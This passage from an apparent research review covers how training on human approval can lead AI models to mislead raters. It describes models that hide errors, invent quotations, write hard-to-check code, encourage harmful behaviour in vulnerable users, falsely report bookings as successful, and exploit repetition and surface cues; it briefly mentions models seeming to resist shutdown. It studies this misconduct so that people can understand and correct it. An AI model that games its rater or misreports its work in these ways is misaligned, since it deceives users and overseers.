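Bloedel and Segal find, like Dall'Ara, that when there are only two states, a sender that only wants approval should give a receiver with limited attention more information than it would give a fully attentive one, because otherwise she won't pay attention. The extra information makes her decisions more accurate.

With many possible states, they find that the sender should give detailed messages that exploit the receiver's inattention and lead her to make mistakes. Bloedel gives the example of a revenue-maximising online retailer. Detailed product information can distract customers and make them more likely to buy something of low quality. Depending on the form of the attention cost, the retailer may also gain by making the presentation simpler or more complex, for example by changing the font, without changing the information.

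A long, detailed answer is therefore poor evidence that a model is honest, since the theory predicts that senders will give detail both when they need to earn a rater's attention and when they benefit from confusing the rater.

These theories assume that the receiver knows the scheme and gives it exactly as much attention as it deserves. They disagree about whether attending to an uninformative message takes effort. In Bloedel and Segal's model, it takes none, even when the receiver attends fully. A rater who has to read 2,000 words to find out that they contain no information is closer to Dall'Ara's receiver, who spends the time whether or not she learns anything.

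### One reason stated several times

An inattentive rater may also fail to notice that two arguments aren't independent, an error called correlation neglect. A model might cite two news articles based on the same press release, or report that it checked a calculation by two methods that share a mistake. In Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, the receiver knows how reliable each message is on its own but doesn't realise that they are connected.

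If a receiver with prior p sees m messages, each of which would justify a belief of q on its own, she reaches

odds after m messages = (odds of q)^m / (odds of p)^(m − 1)

This is the correct formula for independent messages. If the messages all repeat one piece of evidence, the correct belief stays at q.

In the running example, suppose that all right answers and a share x of wrong answers come with a convincing reason. Stated once, the reason multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/x. A rater who counts m statements of the reason as m separate reasons multiplies the odds by 1/x^m. The rater approves if the resulting odds, 0.43 / x^m, are at least 1, so the model can include the reason in up to a share 0.43^(1/m) of its wrong answers. With two statements, this is 65%, or about 46 of the 70 wrong answers. The rater is then 50% confident in answers that are right only 40% of the time.

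| Times the reason is stated | Approvals per 100 answers | False approvals | Correct verdicts | Approvals if the rater requires 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 33 |
| 2 | 76 | 46 | 54 | 45 |
| 3 | 83 | 53 | 47 | 55 |
| 5 | 89 | 59 | 41 | 68 |
| 10 | 94 | 64 | 36 | 82 |

Stating a reason m times has the same effect on this rater as an evidence exponent of m, so the result for two statements is the same as for a rater with an exponent of 2. But the model controls m, while an exponent is a fixed trait of the rater. A stricter standard of proof slows the model down but doesn't stop it, because the model can repeat the reason more often.

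In a 2018 draft, Levy and colleagues proved that repeating one message is the best strategy when the receiver has a yes-or-no choice, as in this example. Concavification also works here, although it fails for correlation neglect in general.

Some raters will notice the repetition and reject every answer. As in the earlier example of base-rate neglect, stating a reason twice therefore helps only if it fools more than 79% of raters.

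A sender can do more harm by coordinating messages that disagree than by repeating one message. Levy and colleagues describe an "evil" sender who wants the receiver to believe the opposite of the truth. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the sender succeeds if the receiver gives the truth a probability of at most one third. With a single message, the sender can succeed a third of the time. Sending copies of that message, however many, always succeeds less than half the time, because a message that supports a conclusion has to appear more often when that conclusion is correct.

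Suppose that the sender has ten messages, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. The receiver expects about six of the ten to support a true claim and about four to support a false one. When the claim is true, the sender arranges for all ten to support it a third of the time, and for exactly four to support it the rest of the time. Each message still supports a true claim 60% of the time, but when only four support it, the receiver gives the claim a probability of just 31%. The sender does the reverse when the claim is false, and so misleads the receiver two thirds of the time.

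Levy and colleagues prove that as the number of messages grows, such a sender can produce any belief in any state with a probability approaching 100%. They present this as a worst case, where the sender can commit to a scheme with unlimited messages and the receiver notices no correlation at all. Training that rewards only approval gives a model no incentive to make raters doubt its right answers, so it is more likely to produce simple repetition. The theorem still shows that checking the reliability of each source separately isn't enough to protect a rater.

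Overlooking a connection can help the receiver when the connection is between features of the world rather than between messages. In an example from Senkov and Kerman (2025), *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, a company cares only about whether a project is profitable, and its consultant cares only about whether it is sustainable. Sustainable projects are more often profitable, but the company treats the two qualities as unrelated. It therefore underestimates how often its interests match the consultant's, and the consultant has to give more reliable advice about profit to persuade it. The company makes the right decision 76% of the time, compared with 70% if it understood the connection.

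Levy and colleagues cite several experiments that support the basic assumption, including one by Enke and Zimmermann (2019) in which people neglected correlations between sources of information. None of these experiments involved rating AI answers.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

A surface cue can be a sensible guide until training makes it common. Suppose that, before training, 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones include a citation. In the running example, 45 answers in 100 have one, and 24 of these are right. A rater who approves the answers with a citation and rejects the rest should be 53% confident in each approval, and gives 73 correct verdicts without checking anything. But if the model learns to add a citation to every answer, the same rule approves all 100 answers, and only 30 verdicts are correct.

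Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in 2023 that crowdworkers noticed fewer of the factual errors in an answer when its tone was assertive. They compared the crowdworkers' judgments with more careful ones made by experts. The models they used are now several generations old, but the finding is about the raters.

More recent evidence suggests that people who read carefully often dislike such cues, while reward models give higher scores to answers that contain them. To isolate each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions. The table shows how often people preferred the version with more of the feature and how often four public reward models scored it higher.

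| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List formatting | about the same as the reward models | 89.5% |

The reward models also scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time, far more often than people preferred it. The vague answers in this test made broad statements about many aspects of a question without explaining any of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may have learned to favour vagueness because vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so raters penalise them less.

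Reward models can match people's preferences on average and still disagree with them about particular answers. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. For list formatting, they disagreed on only about 13%.

The results for jargon show how a reward model can learn a preference that its raters don't have. The training data favoured jargon only slightly, and when the test isolated jargon from other differences, people chose it only about a fifth of the time. The raters who produced the training data may have preferred expert answers, which often contain jargon, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon as well. However, the two sets of judgments came from different people, so differences between the groups may also have contributed.

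We can't conclude that raters like long answers full of technical terms just because a trained model writes them. The preference may have arisen in the reward model, and training would still reinforce such answers.

These figures probably understate how much surface cues influence ordinary raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked participants to pay close attention and justify each choice in detail, and warned that they would not accept careless work. Each participant judged at most three pairs per study. A tired rater on their hundredth comparison may rely on length much more. The researchers also lengthened answers under an instruction to change nothing else, which tends to produce padding. Longer answers in ordinary data often contain more information, so length is a better guide there than in this test. The three judges of vagueness were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were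 testing.

### Style in public rankings

Surface cues also affect public rankings of AI models. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, so votes won through style count as much as any others toward a model's score.

In August 2024, the site's researchers introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds terms for differences in style to the formula:

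log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference

The style features include length and the use of headings, bold text and lists. The researchers estimate γ, the effect of each feature on the votes, together with the models' strengths. Suppose that γ for length is 0.25, and the difference in length is measured as a share of the two answers' combined length. If models A and B are equally strong but A's answers are always twice as long, length adds 0.083 to the log-odds that A wins. A would then win 52% of the votes, which equals a lead of about 14 points on the site's Elo-like scale. A lead of that size can move a model several places in the ranking when the top models' scores are close.

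When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on LMArena for Llama 4 Maverick, but an experimental chat version had earned that rank, not the released model. The experimental version had given voters long, enthusiastic answers with many emojis. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human preferences. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

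The two versions may have differed in ways other than style, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of style alone. It does show that a developer can produce a version that does much better with voters than the one it releases to the public.

LMArena made the style-controlled ranking its default in 2025. The adjustment covers only the features it measures, so it can miss flattery or an assertive tone. It can also underrate a model whose answers are longer because they are more complete, since the formula may attribute part of the voters' preference for completeness to length.

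### Facts the rater can't see

Raters cannot catch some errors by paying closer attention, because the errors are not visible in what they are shown. In OpenAI's early work on RLHF, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters watched it from a single camera angle. The hand learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

Lang and colleagues, whose example of hidden error messages appeared earlier, analyse this problem by comparing two values for each course of events. One is its true value, and the other is the value that the rater expects after seeing only part of it. Overestimation is the amount by which the rater's value is too high, and underestimation is the amount by which it is too low. For any policy,

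average rating − average true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Training selects the policy with the highest average rating. If another policy has the highest true value, the trained policy has a lower true value but a rating at least as high. The difference between rating and true value is therefore larger for the trained policy, so evaluators must overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both.

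Suppose an AI assistant installs software and a rater reads the log. A visible error convinces the rater that the installation failed. A short log without errors makes the rater 90% confident that it succeeded, and a detailed report of a successful installation makes them certain. Writing the report or hiding errors takes time that the assistant could have spent on the installation. The table compares three policies over 100 installations.

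| Policy | Successful installations | Successes the rater expects | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short log, errors visible | 60 | 54 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed report, errors visible | 57 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Short log, errors hidden | 55 | 90 | 40.5 | 5.5 |

The short log with visible errors is the best policy for the user but gets the lowest rating. The detailed report is an example of overjustification. Everything in it is true, and the rater's estimate is exactly right, but the assistant completes three fewer installations because it spends time proving its success. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, and it gets the highest rating by a wide margin. If the developer made it impossible to hide errors, training would still favour the detailed report over the short log.

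When each answer is either right or wrong and the rater is certain of every verdict, the average overestimation equals the share of answers that receive false approval. In the installation example, the rater is not fully certain, so each hidden failure counts as nine tenths of a false approval.

Lang and colleagues assume that the rater knows a log may be incomplete and judges it by what probably happened. In their example, the rater mistakenly keeps the same 90% confidence after the assistant starts hiding its errors.

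The proof also covers some raters who have all the facts but don't read them all. If a rater always reads only the first page of an answer, that page is all they observe, and a model can gain by putting its errors on the second page. The proof doesn't cover a rater who opens pages at random, because it requires the same events to produce the same observations every time. Such a rater would still miss many errors, but no particular page would be certain to go unread.

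## Experiments on whether optimization exploits human weaknesses

In theory, optimizing for approval can produce more misleading answers when evaluators have weaknesses to exploit. A direct test has to optimize a system against people, or a stand-in for them, and then check whether people judge or choose less well. The experiments that come closest differ in whether they tested real people, whether they identified a particular bias, and whether the exploitation came from ordinary training or from a setup built to find it.

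### Raters with three to ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) compared people's judgments of a language model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning, using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, the model answered questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset, which are typically about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Each question offered two answers, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model picked one and argued for it. Raters saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

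In the second task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from a collection called APPS. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every APPS test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

Wen and colleagues used three rewards. For passages, they trained one reward model on about 8,500 human judgments of similar arguments and another on about 38,700 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in APPS. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts more strongly (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as raters' verdicts correlated with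 each other (0.63).

Thirty-five freelancers rated the passages, and 10 students with programming experience rated the programs. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each setup without knowing which version of the model had written each output, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Passages, reward from judgments of arguments | Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
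| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setup. The false positive rate, in the last row, rose by 24.1 points in the first column and 18.3 points for programs. This rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each setup.

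Less effort by the raters doesn't explain the result. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the model's training. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible raters don't explain the result either, since 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the training.

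As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models using correctness itself as the reward. Correctness improved, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the outputs misleading.

Before training, the model's arguments sometimes cited irrelevant evidence or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, they were more consistent, and raters found their invented quotations and statistics more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and a more complicated structure, so raters had to rely on their own tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed all the tests that raters wrote but only 26.8% of those in APPS. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its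 clearer layout made the error easy to find.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and reran part of the training. They had planned to extend the experiment to feedback from AI judges, but became suspicious when each of their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already answered B 88.5% of the time.

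They found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the typical passage length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set, and 86.4% in the validation set, lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were given no passage, only the question, the two answers and the model's argument.

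This left the model little room to improve. If it answered the remaining 12% or so of questions perfectly and guessed the others, it would be right about 56% of the time, though this limit is rough because a shortened passage can contain a useful hint without settling the question. According to Chandna and colleagues, accuracy in the original experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward was about 52% before training and 50% after. The setup therefore made an improvement in correctness unlikely. The model could still earn more reward by arguing more convincingly, and a reward model without the passage can't penalise invented evidence.

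Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. Many passages were too long for Llama 2, so they used the newer Llama 3.1 as the language model. They also had the language model reason before choosing an answer, and changed the reward model's instructions to focus on evidence and on whether quotations matched the passage. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

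In another run, the researchers kept the new model and instructions but again gave the language model shortened passages and the reward model none. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passages produced most of the improvement. However, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their rerun of the original setup. Either the new model or the new instructions could explain this difference, and the researchers did not test them separately.

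Whether that run showed reward hacking, which means raising the reward without achieving its purpose, depends on the exact definition. Chandna and colleagues concluded that it did not, because accuracy did not fall. Under Wen and colleagues' definition, a rising reward with no real gain in correctness would be enough. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could still become more persuasive, and only a test with people would show whether it had.

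The programming task had a less severe version of the same problem. A 384-token limit cut off the problem description in 30% to 35% of cases. The same limit applied to the programs, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, repair the other setup for passages or repeat the human study. Each repaired run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and their budget did not allow many such runs.

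They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object to the claim that Wen and colleagues observed this under a standard version of RLHF. They think the flaws in the setup probably inflated the effects.

### The reply and what remains of the result

Wen and colleagues published a reply alongside the critique in December 2025. They said they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate flawed human supervision, but had not instructed the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or directly rewarded deception. In their view, using a reward that a model can exploit doesn't make the resulting deception intentional, since the reward models developers normally use are exploitable too. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

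The researchers also defended their setup as realistic. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a person with too little time to check a long article. Earlier experiments on AI debate had likewise given judges less information than the debaters. They justified shortening the passages by noting that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents.

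A reward model that isn't given the text is only partly comparable to a hurried person. Before training, the raters in the study gave correct verdicts on passages 57% to 59% of the time, so three minutes with the text helped them at least a little, and the reward model gets no such help. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in one of the debate experiments had a tool for verifying quotations, and in some versions heard an opposing debater, while the reward model had neither.

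They also say that the original paper never mentions these design choices. A table in its appendix does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the language model's inputs, even though that model saw part of the passage. Readers therefore could not have learned from the table that the two models received different information.

The critique doesn't undermine the measurements of human error, because the raters had the full passage and nobody has shown that their verdicts were recorded or scored incorrectly. The study is still evidence that arguments optimized to convince a judge that can't see the text can also mislead hurried people who have it. This could matter wherever a reward model scores claims about documents it can't see, but the study doesn't show how often that happens in commercial training.

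Raters also erred more often than they would have if they had known the policy and reasoned well about it. A rater who rejected every output unread would be wrong as often as the model was right, about half the time for passages. With the first reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after training. If exactly half the answers were right, raters must have approved wrong answers 17 percentage points more often than right ones. Before training, they had approved right answers 14 points more often.

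The same seems to be true of programs. Chandna and colleagues found that the starting model solved about 35% of problems, so a rater who rejected every program would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The actual raters were wrong 45.7% of the time. However, they did not know how the model had changed, and that alone can produce such errors. The size of the gap is also uncertain because each setup had only 250 questions.

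*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Fluri helped to supervise, argues that researchers should run control experiments to rule out simpler explanations before attributing human-like failings to an AI system. It cites a study in which models appeared to resist shutdown. Later work traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and a reward for finishing the task. The missing control for the passages is a human study of a model trained with the full text. If raters still approved more wrong answers, missing information could not be the only cause.

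### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

Behaviour that exploits a reward model affects people only if it also works on them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this kind of transfer in simple games. They trained a neural network on records of people's choices to predict what a person would do next. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to steer this simulated person towards a chosen outcome. Finally, the adversary played against new people.

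In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, either of which might give a reward. The adversary's goal was to make people prefer one of the squares. It could control when each square gave a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time.

The adversary tended to place rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Against this adversary, the simulated person chose the target square 76.4% of the time. About three quarters of the effect above 50% carried over to people, even though the simulation was based on a different group of participants.

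The adversary's success depended on a good model of human learning. Another adversary, trained against a standard learning algorithm instead of human data, reached only 58.1% against the simulated person.

The second game showed a smaller effect. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared, which raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7.

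The third game was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible returned a lot in the early rounds, then sharply less, and nothing in the last. It earned significantly more than a partner that returned random amounts. Another adversary, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, reduced the gap between them, so the same method can serve a benign goal.

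These results show that optimizing against a learned model of people can find strategies that work on real people. They don't identify a particular bias, and Dezfouli and colleagues left the relationship between the adversary's strategies and known cognitive biases for future research. Some of the effect in the first game may not reflect an error, since a perfect reasoner who had seen only one square give a reward might also prefer it. The participants were also choosing actions in a game, not judging whether an answer was true.

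### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on the reactions of users instead of paid raters. They started with Llama 3 8B, a model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four situations:

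- Users in a conversation resembling therapy wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim success or to talk them out of booking.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to try it.
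- Users revealed their political opinions through their questions. The model learned to agree with even extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. When the researchers let one trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

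In a further experiment on the therapy conversations, only some users rewarded harmful advice. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give it to them and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. The model needed some way to recognise these users, but they did not have to be described as gullible.

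A small minority of vulnerable users is enough for a model to learn to exploit them, because training adjusts its answers to each prompt. When a model can't tell raters apart, as in the earlier example of base-rate neglect, exploiting a bias increases approval only if most raters have it. A model that can recognise vulnerable users gains approval from them without losing any from the rest. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually harder to target, because the model has no information about who will judge its answer.

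Standard tests were poor at detecting the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they no longer differed from the original model's. Mixing safety data into the training did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. But it improved the model's test scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

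The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. This often helped, but not always. In the booking task, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to detect. Shapira and colleagues' proposed penalty for agreement has the same weakness.

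The experiment shows that training can find and target a weakness, but the researchers supplied the weakness through the simulated users' instructions. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of these reactions are unrealistic for most people. They did not test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems, and instead cited the study by Wen and colleagues as supporting evidence from real people. A later critique of that study, which Carroll co-wrote after co-writing this paper, makes the support weaker than it seemed in 2024.

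### Training for persuasion

The largest of these experiments with people optimized for changes of opinion instead of approval. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tens of thousands of people in the UK talked about political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. People rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

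In one part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a method much like RLHF. They trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. They then used best-of-N selection, in which the language model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and the person received the one with the highest predicted effect.

This selection increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points for two open models from the Llama 3.1 family. For the smaller model, the effect of a conversation rose from about 6 points to 9. The share of accurate factual claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Selection added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less, so the reward model had fewer distinct options to choose from.

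Instructions could have a larger effect on accuracy. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

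False claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told a model to invent information, its claims became less accurate, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Across the experiments, conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, but false claims had no clear extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

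The number of claims doesn't fully explain the 2.3-point gain in persuasion. Comparisons between instructions suggest that each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model's selections added 1.15 claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points of the gain. The rest must have come from other differences between the replies, unless claims have a larger effect in this setting.

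Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training methods. In these conditions, models made 22.1 factual claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

People who change their minds after hearing evidence aren't necessarily making an error. The study didn't measure how far each piece of evidence should have moved them, or whether they gave false claims too much weight. It does show that optimizing a model for its effect on people can make it less accurate even when nobody rewards inaccuracy. Training on approval might not have the same result, because a person can find a reply persuasive and still dislike it.

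### Known weaknesses and ordinary training

| Experiment | Who was tested | Weakness identified | Source of the exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about passages | Paid raters | None, only more errors | Reinforcement learning with a reward model that lacked the passage |
| Programs | Students with programming experience | Reliance on a few simple tests | A reward designed to imitate those tests |
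| Games | Online workers | None named | An adversary trained to steer people |
| Conversations with users | Language models | Rewarding harmful or false replies | Training on feedback that contained the weakness |
| Political conversations | Adults in the UK | None, only larger changes of opinion | Selection and instructions aimed at persuasion |

Human weaknesses are clearest in the experiments where researchers built them into the reward or the feedback. The programming task comes closest to linking a known weakness to errors by real people. In the pilot study, raters relied on a few simple tests, and after the model was trained, they approved wrong programs that passed the tests they wrote. This is consistent with limited attention, but the shortened problem descriptions may also have contributed, and the researchers had built the raters' reliance on a few simple tests into the reward.

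Limited attention is only one possible explanation for the raters' errors on the passages. Raters may also have treated quotations as a sign of quality, or given too much weight to several arguments that relied on the same invented evidence. Varying the time limit would help separate these explanations. If raters with 30 minutes no longer made more errors after the model's training, lack of time would be a likely cause. Removing the quotations while keeping the rest of the argument would test whether raters treated them as a sign of quality. Wen and colleagues used one time limit for each task and did not compare raters of different ability.

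Evidence from ordinary commercial training is harder to interpret. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of user feedback on the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two earlier versions of GPT-4o that they believe to be about the same size. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had changed the training for its own purposes and has not published enough detail to show whether human approval caused the difference. Both versions also had instructions to persuade.

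Experiments without people can't settle whether the errors in ratings are exploitable. For example, Wu's test with randomly flipped labels measured damage to the training signal, but not whether people would have approved the selected answers.

The source of the exploitation also affects how well it can be detected. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version of the method had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. An improved version did little better than chance on the programs from Wen and colleagues' own training. Either the two kinds of error differ inside the model, or the second model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong. Either way, success at detecting deliberate deception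 would be a poor guide to detecting errors that training on a flawed reward had made convincing.

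## Inferring the bias and correcting the ratings

A developer who knew how raters err could correct their ratings before training on them. But a choice that comes from a bias can look exactly like one that comes from a preference, so the developer may not be able to infer how raters err from the ratings alone.

### Why choices alone can't reveal a bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an AI system could work out what people want by watching what they do. Their argument goes as follows:

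1. A person's choices depend on what the person wants and on how they turn wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner, and it includes every bias.
2. An observer sees only the choices.
3. For anything the person might want, some planner would produce exactly the choices observed.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the right combination.

Suppose a rater picks an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user. There are at least four possible explanations for this choice.

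| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| The accurate answer | Mistakes agreement for accuracy |
| Agreement | Picks the wanted answer without error |
| Correction | Always picks the less wanted answer |
| Neither | Picks agreement out of habit |

A developer who wants to satisfy this rater should train the model to correct users in the first case and to agree with them in the second. More choices of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, because all four predict them equally well.

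The fourth step of the argument is that simplicity doesn't rule out the third explanation, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the wants and the planner barely lengthens the program. Explaining every choice as habit is also about as simple as an explanation can be, since it only lists the choices. A sensible explanation has to include much more, such as why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

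Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is more complex. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability, so even ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. The sensible explanation could therefore still be the most probable if it were the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt that it is.

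### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions that observation can't supply. In one example, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, because he seems confident, that he has the better hand. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would show which she wants, but only if we assume that she then does what she wants.

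For ratings, fairly modest assumptions may be enough to infer the bias. Suppose a developer asks raters which of two answers is more accurate and includes some questions with known answers. On those questions, raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 90% of the time when the user is right and 40% of the time when the user is wrong. If accuracy and agreement each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of a choice, accuracy adds 1.30 and agreement adds 0.90.

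The developer can now correct ratings on other questions. If raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, its log-odds are 0.49. Subtracting the bias of 0.90 gives −0.41, which means that without the bias raters would choose the agreeing answer only 40% of the time and would favour the answer that corrects the user.

This calculation assumes that raters were trying to pick the accurate answer and that their bias is equally strong on questions without known answers. The second assumption is doubtful because questions with known answers are often easier, and in the misconception test by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers preferred the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

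In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues made similar assumptions and tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated people moving through small grid worlds to reach rewards. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and some also acted partly at random. A neural network learned how these simulated people planned, and the researchers used it to infer where the rewards were.

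They tried two ways of breaking the tie. One gave the network 7,000 examples with known rewards, and the other started it as a near-perfect planner, on the assumption that people are usually reasonable. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by optimizing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
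| Assume random errors only | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner from a near-perfect start | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither | 2.6% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on an assumption that breaks the tie. Learning a bias also had a drawback, since the neural network planned less accurately than an exact planner. When the simulated people acted without noise, an exact planner that ignored their biases beat the learned one in every case, scoring 87.5% to 98.9%. But with noise, the exact planner's score fell below 10% for two of the six types.

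A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a larger and a smaller reward lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger one despite the danger, which reveals their preference.

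### How far a wrong model of the rater can mislead

No developer will have a perfect model of its raters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in such a model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence between a person's actual choices and those the model predicts.

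Hong and colleagues prove that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of that person's behavior can, in the worst case, produce an error in the inferred reward of more than half the maximum (in squared distance). Their proof constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but deviates from it at the actions that the observer happened to record. They consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

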